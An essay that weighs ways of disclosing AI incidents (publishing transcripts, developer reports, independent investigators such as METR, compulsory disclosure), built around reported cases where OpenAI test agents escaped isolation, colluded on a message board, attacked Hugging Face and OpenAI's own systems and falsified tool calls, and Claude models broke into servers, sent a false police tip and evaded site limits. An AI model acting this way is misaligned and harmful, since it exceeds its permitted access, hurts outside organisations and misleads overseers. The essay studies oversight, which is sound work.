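Many people wanted more detail from OpenAI in July without asking for transcripts. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as wanting far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Penligent, an AI security company, listed eight things OpenAI had yet to disclose, including which models took part, how they got out and what they accessed. OpenAI's August report answered most of these in ordinary prose.

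John Schulman's questions are harder to answer that way. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, called for a detailed transcript. He asked whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether there had been some "value drift" between it and its subagents. He also asked, "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

A top-level agent divides a job among subagents. If it knew that a subagent was breaking into another company and let it continue, the model itself was willing to hack, and retraining it is the obvious remedy. But if the top-level agent gave a harmless instruction and the subagent went further on its own, the weak point is how the work was handed over, and a monitor that reads only the top-level agent's reasoning would miss the problem. Hugging Face's server logs could look identical in both cases, so a researcher needs the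 reasoning at each level and the messages between levels to tell them apart.

The transcripts cast doubt on the question's premise, Schulman's picture of one agent in charge of others. After OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August, Forlini reported that the model had "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which fits that picture. But METR, drawing on the transcripts, describes agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. If that is right, there may have been no top-level agent to know about the attack. Something like drift did still occur between equals, because some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group.

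A few excerpts can show how one agent justified itself. METR prints three passages of reasoning, from three different agents, to illustrate a typical path into the attack. But readers can't judge from three passages whether the path was typical, and a larger sample doesn't help much if the developer picked it. OpenAI eventually gave METR a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which METR says "greatly strengthened the scientific value" of its report. Researchers therefore need a large sample that the developer did not select, plus the particular runs in which something changed, but probably not every transcript.

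The case for publishing extends to runs from before the attack. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. Even if OpenAI published all the July transcripts, they would show the resulting behaviour but not how the agents acquired it.

In July, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, posted 13 points that he wanted OpenAI to address, including whether the two models had colluded. Soon afterwards, OpenAI let him and two other people into its offices to read transcripts. The three learned a great deal, which is good evidence that narrower access can serve science without a public release.

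METR's inquiry had two scientific weaknesses. First, OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR read came from 7 July or later, so the earlier training incidents were out of scope. Second, no other team repeated the analysis. METR used AI models to help with it, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that these models were "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Another team with different tools might reach different conclusions, but it can't try while the transcripts stay at OpenAI.

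Giving several research groups access would largely solve that second problem. A public release might not lead to many more serious analyses, because they can be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits during its investigation. On scientific grounds alone, wide access for researchers looks sufficient, so the case for full publication is fairly weak.

### Checking the company's account

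Zack Korman, a security specialist, and Deborah Raji, who researches the auditing of AI systems, argue that outsiders need raw records to check what a company says about its own incident. Publication meets this need better than a narrower release, which leaves the public to trust someone else's reading of the records.

The German wiki shows why people want to check. By collusion.wiki's reading of the visitor records, OpenAI employees first looked at the agents' pages on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. Neither OpenAI's nor METR's August report explicitly mentions the wiki. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, says OpenAI responded only after Reuters reported the episode. Collusion.wiki believes these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so a report on that attack could leave them out without saying anything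 false, but readers still had no way to learn of them from OpenAI. Readers also have no way to check Sam Altman's assurance, reported on 6 October by Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, that none of the incidents still to be disclosed is as severe as those already public.

Outsiders need more evidence to check some claims than others. Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for the agents' first commands at Modal, and a few hours of tool calls might well resolve the discrepancy. To support a claim that nothing else happened, outsiders would need the full set of transcripts and independent logs confirming that the set was complete, although a single transcript could refute the claim.

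Publishing the records of a known incident lets outsiders check the account of that incident, but it doesn't reveal other incidents the company has left out. The complete transcripts of the July attack would probably not have revealed the wiki posts, because they came from different runs on a different task. Outsiders found the posts and the links because the agents had left them on public websites.

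The usual alternative is for independent investigators to review the evidence on the public's behalf and say what the company removed. METR states in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement deals well with deletions from the report, but it can't cover questions outside the investigators' remit, which in METR's case excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

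No one can choose in advance everyone who would notice something in the transcripts. The engineers at Parse found the links because they were trying to work out whether agents had used their product, and a developer would be very unlikely to pick them as investigators. They and their co-authors say their findings had never been public, including that agents ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive. This unpredictability is the best argument for publishing the transcripts rather than releasing them more narrowly. It applies to the whole set, because nobody knows beforehand which part a stranger will recognise.

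Even so, Swarm traces does not include everything its researchers had. They removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took out user and repository names at Hugging Face's request, and withheld whatever they could not decode. They published four days after first contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI would have to take the same precautions with transcripts that involve many more organisations, some of which it has not yet notified.

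## The case for publishing only the developer's own report

Some of the people who want transcripts published would settle for a good account of what they contain. In their view, the developer should investigate the incident, notify everyone its agents reached and publish its findings, but could keep the raw records to itself. OpenAI took roughly this position in July, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee, and would publish a technical report at the end. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has followed this approach strictly, since OpenAI let METR read transcripts and Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation. But each company has also written long reports of its own, which give a fair idea of what the approach produces.

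### Why the developer might investigate best

Only the developer can stop its agents, and it needs its own records to know what to stop. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day in July when it began reviewing transcripts. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An outsider who had to negotiate access first would have been too late to do either. This is a good reason for the developer to investigate first, but not for it to be the only investigator. OpenAI was also slower to publish than Hugging Face, which released its timeline (23 pages, according to Fortune (2026)) on 27 July. OpenAI's report came out 30 days later.

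The developer also knows things that the transcripts of an incident don't contain. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An outsider could have counted the tasks on the board, but only OpenAI had the results of all its models' earlier attempts. OpenAI also reviewed millions of other runs, including runs from training. In one training run behind the model that led the intrusion, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messages between agents rose sharply. METR could not have found this, because OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents from METR's inquiry.

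A developer's report can protect the organisations that agents reached by withholding their names. OpenAI's report calls the host of one misused account "Organization 1", whose identity would be hard to hide in a transcript full of addresses, page text and error messages. A report can also leave out working attack code. Before publishing, OpenAI reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped test the fixes. Its report still describes several of the agents' techniques in some detail, so the protection depends on what the developer leaves out.

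### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI's technical report covers the test environment, the agents' activity before July, the intrusion, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, the response and the planned fixes. It ends with a table of events from 20 April to 20 July. Some of this was already public, because OpenAI staff had described the message board at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and given a timeline that began with a training run on 7 May. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether they meant training or a test of a finished model, and suspected that the answer was central to what went wrong. The report makes clear that the intrusion happened during tests, but that the model behind it had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available.

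OpenAI says in its report that CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but also describes the firm as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike validated or what evidence it saw, and the report contains no statement from CrowdStrike. Readers therefore know that a reputable firm checked something, but not how much to trust any particular part of the report.

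The admissions about missed warnings are more persuasive, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* leads with them. OpenAI adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May. OpenAI's report does not explain why that knowledge never reached them, which is probably the most important question about the company's conduct. OpenAI writes that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but does not promise in the report to publish the result.

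The largest omission is the agents' reasoning. The 37-page report quotes one note that an agent left for others, but no chain of thought. A companion post published the same day includes about a dozen short excerpts, which do not flatter the company. In one, an agent calls its own actions "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to its goal. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, shortened some with ellipses and did not identify the runs, so readers can't tell what it removed or how many agents had similar doubts.

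Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists other gaps. OpenAI's report contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's, and omits both the prompt and the messages OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard prompts as they are or rewrite them, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about which it did. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents disobeyed a limit or were never given one.

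### How OpenAI's account changed

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an essay comparing the two companies' accounts up to mid-August, defends both for revising what they had said. A dated correction records what an organisation knew and when, and the essay argues that the failure would be changing a claim silently. On 30 July, Hugging Face replaced a firm statement that the stolen datasets held answers with one about apparent connections, so two wordings of its timeline are in circulation.

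By that standard, OpenAI did well in July, when it added dated updates to its first post. It did less well in August, because that report has no list of corrections and readers have to compare the documents to find what changed.

| Point | July account | August account | Marked as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | A "pre-release model" (21 July); a research prototype never meant for release (28 July) | As on 28 July. A different model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, took part in attacks on OpenAI's own systems | July change: yes, by a dated update. August addition: no |
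| Motive | To take test solutions from Hugging Face | Technical report: much the same. Companion post: most agents already had the flags but thought the scoring program required more | No |
| Route to the internet | Agents moved through the research network to a machine with internet access | Agents made the package service send requests for them | No; the 28 July update names the service but corrects nothing |
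| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the "anomalous activity internally" | The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face | No |
| Earlier escapes | Not mentioned | Unintended internet access from May, administrator control of the package service in June | No, though OpenAI had disclosed part of this at Black Hat |
| Other services | Not mentioned (21 July); four accounts on four services (28 July) | One account and one customer's application described, without a tally of the four | July change: yes. August change: no |
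| CrowdStrike | Named on 29 July | Retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers | July addition: yes. August detail: no |

The change about discovery matters most for judging the company. The July post credits OpenAI's security team straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack. But OpenAI's alarm went off six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and it concerned something else. OpenAI had labelled the July findings preliminary, and an honest mistake or loose wording is quite likely one day after it made the connection. Even so, anyone who read only the July post would still have the wrong impression, and readers of the August report alone wouldn't know there had been anything to correct.

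The two documents of 26 August don't quite agree on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes in the technical report that the agents looked to cheat by finding solutions online. The companion post adds that the agents were worried about the scoring program, which brings its account close to METR's conclusion.

### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic found more incidents as it searched more widely. The fourth, which it disclosed in September, dated from January but had not come up in the July search of 141,006 runs. By September the company had scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, tried eight times to leave the task, and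 then attacked a stranger's machine, believing it was part of the exercise.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) describes how Anthropic widened its search for such actions. In July, Anthropic mainly examined cyber tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It then added tests in which Claude searches real websites, and finally training environments with internet access and its staff's use of Claude.

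The incidents fall into four groups: running commands on someone else's server, submitting real forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and finished its calculation there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. Claude Mythos 5 twice accessed public data that agencies charge a fee for.

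Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less serious than the earlier ones. It briefed the White House and informed each government agency involved. It withheld most of the organisations' names at their request, to protect their systems. It has cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

The Philadelphia police chose to give their own account of an incident involving Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July the model, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent them an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department says its system flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to the Real-Time Crime Center. It also says Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police ten days later, on 8 October,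 after technical confirmation.

The department called the delay "unacceptable", and the case weakens the argument from speed. In July, Anthropic had needed only three days to send notices about more complicated incidents. Confirming that a form had gone to the police should have been fairly easy, since the transcript recorded what Claude had done. A developer can act fast, but whether it does depends on how alarming it judges the incident to be.

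A developer can decide not to report an incident at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those contained within their own systems. In August, OpenAI did disclose the attacks on its own infrastructure, but it was already explaining a public incident.

### What an outsider could check

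Developers have reasons to be accurate even when nobody else can see their transcripts. Hugging Face has its own logs, so it could easily expose a false statement about its servers. But such logs cover only some of what the companies have published. The statements below come from the companies' reports or from press accounts of them.

| Statement | Who could check it without the transcripts | With what |
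|---|---|---|
| The package service had a previously unknown flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2026-66384 | Anyone | The public vulnerability record and JFrog's notices |
| ExploitGym's published scoring rules require both the flag and the intended method | Anyone | The test's paper and public code |
| Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face | Its server logs |
| Claude sent a false tip on 18 July | Philadelphia police | The tip and the department's records |
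| Anthropic notified every party affected by the four earlier incidents | Each party, for itself only | The notice it received |
| Claude was producing example text, not trying to deceive the police | Nobody | – |
| The Opus 4.6 model considered that its target might be an unrelated party in 1% of its reasoning blocks | Nobody | – |
| OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted staff over a day before the breach | Nobody | – |

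A victim that kept good logs can mostly check what the agents did to its systems, but not why they did it. A developer's own report can therefore serve Hugging Face reasonably well on the damage, while still leaving everyone else to rely on the developer's word about the model.

Withholding the names of affected organisations makes the developer's account even harder to check. It protects those organisations, and they may well be right to insist on it, but they are also the only outsiders who could confirm or dispute the account. A university that has received a notice can compare it with its own logs, but members of the public can't ask the university what it found if they don't know which one it is. No affected organisation can tell whether the developer missed another one.

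OpenAI's claim about its monitor is the hardest to assess and matters most to whether the same thing could happen again. An outsider would need the July transcripts, the monitor and a large sample of harmless runs to test it. The harmless runs are necessary because a monitor that alerts staff constantly would also have alerted them in July. Even if the claim is true, somebody has to act on the alert, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

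## The case for access by independent investigators

A few outsiders could test OpenAI's claim about its monitor without anyone publishing the July transcripts. They could read the transcripts at the company's offices, run the monitor over them and announce the result. Supporters of such access accept that transcripts contain trade secrets, attack methods and other people's data, but they don't think the developer should be the only one to interpret them. The investigators would see the raw evidence on agreed terms, reach their own conclusions, and publish as much of the supporting material as the developer allows.

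A developer will agree to this only if it trusts the investigators to keep its secrets. In a February post, METR (2026) describes sorting what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR had also handled companies' confidential material before. In a review published in March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's views on automated research, says that METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Both reviews judged arguments that the company had already written, whereas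 at OpenAI METR had to work out what had happened.

### The terms at OpenAI

In July, METR proposed an inquiry in which outside experts could run the models involved as well as search the training data, according to The Decoder's summary. On 29 July it agreed to a smaller inquiry, in which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research under contract to METR, would spend two days at OpenAI. Two further invitations brought the total to six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it the roughly $400,000 in AI credits that it used.

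The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the main actions, in order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
- Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

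OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The others closely resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because if the test was badly designed, some of the blame would fall on people outside the company. The question was still fair, since ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way.

METR had also wanted to know whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. The agreement excluded these questions, along with OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repairs. METR could not assess whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so an organisation that suspected they had attacked it could learn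 little from METR's report.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. It told METR that it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but the agreement did not let METR check the start date. The inquiry left out the days between 13 and 19 July, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

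### How the evidence grew

When the three investigators arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more and got roughly 200 further transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million board entries late on their final day. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the most active attackers, but it can easily miss agents that prepared the attack or joined it by another route.

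On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets, but said it was willing to continue with the data it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that assembling everything would take substantially more time.

METR then estimated how much of the record it was missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and having AI agents search its transcripts for the writer of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attackers' activity.

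For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board, so nobody had to judge which runs were relevant. The search produced 1,196 transcripts. Some were already in the earlier set, and the combined total was about 1,300.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 in all |
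| Message-board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Speed limit on AI analysis (tokens, or units of text, per minute) | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| What METR could add | A partial draft without confident conclusions | Approximate times for actions, the main kinds of message, the agents' reasoning about ethical limits | The large joint projects in order, and the discovery that agents had falsified some tool calls |

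The fuller records let METR correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the agents' messages and reasoning, and METR took it for a stage in one of their projects. On its last visit, METR learned that the word was usually the name of an agent, which had issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR's early drafts had given a quite different account of how the agents organised themselves. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what happened "shifted greatly" once it had the more complete data.

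METR's experience is good evidence for letting investigators come back. It couldn't have known on 29 July which transcripts to ask for, and it could show that the selection was inadequate only after days of working with it. But METR had no right to a second or third visit. If OpenAI had refused, METR could have done little more than publish its doubts about the data.

OpenAI also benefited, because METR's check showed how much OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had left out, and OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings for its own report.

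### What the investigators could not examine

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, which METR could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that METR could not test any explanation by re-running the model under changed conditions. OpenAI could presumably have restored the model in an isolated environment for a few supervised experiments, though perhaps not within a month.

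METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It requested datasets, and OpenAI's staff prepared them. The storage area that held the message board contained about 18.8 million other entries, which METR examined with the help of an OpenAI researcher. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 tool calls so that METR could check its method.

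METR recorded one promising lead but could not pursue it because it was barred from studying the agents' training. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, one of whom mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. If so, the remedy would be to change the training, because stricter isolation would only hide the tendency.

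METR had little time even for the questions it could pursue. The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and Cotra told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that they stayed until ten each night. Late in the inquiry they discovered that agents had persuaded another agent to end its own run early to send back information about the scoring program, but they did not have time to find out how the experiment went. After leaving, they also found small gaps in their notes. For example, they couldn't confirm whether one agent had carried out a similar experiment or only decided to, because they could no longer check the transcript at OpenAI.

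On-site reading protects the developer's secrets, but it makes follow-up questions harder to answer. An investigator who finds an ambiguous sentence in the draft a week later has to ask for another visit, ask the company to look it up, or admit the uncertainty in print. METR often admitted the uncertainty, but it could have resolved some of these questions in minutes with the transcript open.

### The right to redact

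Before the work began, OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but kept the right to remove any other non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted a draft after each visit, and OpenAI returned comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. Where OpenAI removed something, the two organisations tried to agree on a rough description for readers of what was missing.

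A redaction statement is the investigator's public statement of whether removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR's, at the top of the report, begins "Except where explicitly noted", so important material may be missing where a note marks the place, and readers need to check the notes. In one, METR writes that OpenAI withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used, but doesn't say how much it mattered. In another, METR writes that the details OpenAI removed about how often the agents' working environments reset were not material to understanding the incident. OpenAI also removed the method behind one of METR's estimates of missing data, part of the name of an influential agent, and all but thirty of the direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

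METR had used a simpler form of this in 2025. After it evaluated GPT-5, a post by Sato for METR on the forum LessWrong listed three things missing from the public version: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list helps readers judge for themselves how much the omissions matter. For example, a reader who cares about the model's reasoning learns that longer extracts exist.

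By May 2026 METR distinguished between clean and "qualified" statements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four AI companies had given it confidential information, says it was "a subjective judgment call" whether a removed passage was relevant enough to require a qualified statement. Companies had cut several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not think those cuts required one. A clean statement therefore means that the investigators would reach the same conclusions without the missing passages, though readers may still lack evidence they would need to be persuaded.

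A redaction statement is also limited to removals. METR says that after feedback from OpenAI it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Most of these changes were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and could spot errors. But a company can do more for its reputation by getting a damaging finding moved from the first page to the fiftieth than by deleting a number, and the statement would not reveal the move. Publishing the company's written comments beside the final report, with any secrets redacted, would help readers spot such changes.

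### Who chose the investigators

Jackson and Ford, who write for the newsletter Transformer, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and describe the three investigators as among the most respected people in their field. But they object that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also point out that to read most of the evidence, the team had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. METR concedes that it could not rule out being misled by this model.

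The New York Times article similarly complains that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. The terms actually covered 18 days, but the complaint is almost exactly right about the evidence, nearly all of which came from 7 July or later. Buck Shlegeris told the paper that METR had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators, so he had no obvious reason to disparage the inquiry. He thinks the public can learn more about how serious the incident was, and whether the company is fixing the problem, from the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

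He is probably right about severity. An agent that can take control of the systems its developer uses to run and watch it is more worrying than one that steals test data. But three people could not properly read even the transcripts they had. If they had been given a wider range of dates but the same six days, they would have learned a little about the whole summer and less about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's restriction on dates did real damage only in combination with its limits on people and time, and a larger inquiry would have required OpenAI to relax all three.

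Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the idea that trade secrets require such tight terms. She told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the collaboration was "an important precedent" and promised to use its lessons to support later investigations better. METR also calls it an excellent precedent for giving outsiders access. However, another developer with an embarrassing incident can cite it to justify choosing the dates.

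METR's reliance on AI companies for access threatens its independence more than money does. It is funded by donations and, according to its donation page, cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. But a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR next time, and there are few other places to study an unreleased model.

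METR's investigators write in a footnote that they were aware, while they worked, that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this "impacted judgment calls" they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR similarly says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced how it designed that exercise.

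The bias described in the footnote would push towards gentler wording and fewer disputes over redactions, so the report's unflattering findings deserve more trust than its flattering ones. METR stated that about 700 agents joined the attack, many of them recognising that it was out of scope, despite a process biased towards OpenAI. Its praise for OpenAI's openness deserves a bit more caution. The footnote doesn't identify any particular judgement call, though, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect was a softened adjective or a dropped paragraph.

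The concern behind the footnote is legitimate too. If METR had fought over every redaction and never been given access to another company, the public would know less about the next incident. But investigators shouldn't have to be less candid about one incident to get access to the next, and they will have to as long as access is voluntary. Jackson and Ford report that Cotra herself thinks the public shouldn't have to rely on companies choosing to bring in investigators or share data.

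### Anthropic's broader terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement that addresses several of these complaints. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

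UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by the technology site TechCrunch, adds that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. This is better than a redaction statement alone because it gives the company a reason to avoid cuts that the investigators would publicly dispute. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR had to look for wording that both sides could accept. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, so the investigators may hear about things they wouldn't have known to request.

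METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is creating two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without permission, while those at the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank doesn't choose its regulator. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. Still, METR has twice as many people at Anthropic as it had at OpenAI,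 and they can stay longer than the two days they had there.

### Conclusions without the key evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how little a redaction statement can do when the company removes a lot. The assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's research rather than an incident, and the work began before the October arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, and it saw no evidence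 of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further.

METR told readers that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The removed findings include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building more capable successors). Readers can see the estimate of past speed, with its margin of error, and dispute it, but for the claim about bottlenecks, which matters more for what happens next, they have METR's conclusion without the reasons for it.

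The warning helps because readers then know to treat part of the report as expert testimony. Otherwise, they might take the published evidence for the whole case and decide that METR had overreached. But they still can't tell whether the missing analysis was strong or weak, or whether another expert would read it the same way. thezvi finds the result believable largely because it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have said and the trend he already saw. That is reasonable, but it means the report confirmed his view more than it gave him new evidence to examine.

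Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he writes, and he accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. If he is right about those risks, even a government with no commercial interest in Anthropic might make some of the same cuts.

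The assessment also shows that an investigator can criticise a company that controls what the investigator can publish. METR had read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, which no outsider could have reached from what Anthropic had published. METR couldn't give its more detailed estimates, so readers have only a rough idea of how much the public report understates the acceleration.

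The reported terms for the embedded team might not allow cuts this extensive. An explanation of why research is speeding up isn't customer data or legal advice, and only part of it would naturally count as model architecture. Either the six researchers will be able to publish more than their colleagues did in November, or Anthropic will interpret "architecture" broadly and METR will have to decide whether to object in public.

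METR is investigating the break-ins by Claude models separately, and neither its October announcement nor its November assessment covers them. By mid-November, METR's home page featured its OpenAI inquiry and its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but no report on the break-ins. In the OpenAI inquiry, METR had published its findings 28 days after signing the agreement. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing an outside review. More than three months later, the organisations that Claude attacked still had only Anthropic's explanation for the attacks.

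## The case for compulsory disclosure to a public authority

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed to it. A company has the most reason to refuse, or to set narrow terms, when its records are most damaging, so a voluntary system is likely to fail when outsiders most need it. This is the main argument for giving a public authority a legal right to the evidence. The authority would choose the dates and the questions, and a company that withheld records would be breaking the law.

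An authority could also collect records from several developers at once, which would have helped after different developers' models attacked the same website in Irregular's tests. Its staff would not need an invitation to the next inquiry, so they would have less reason than METR's team had to soften a report.

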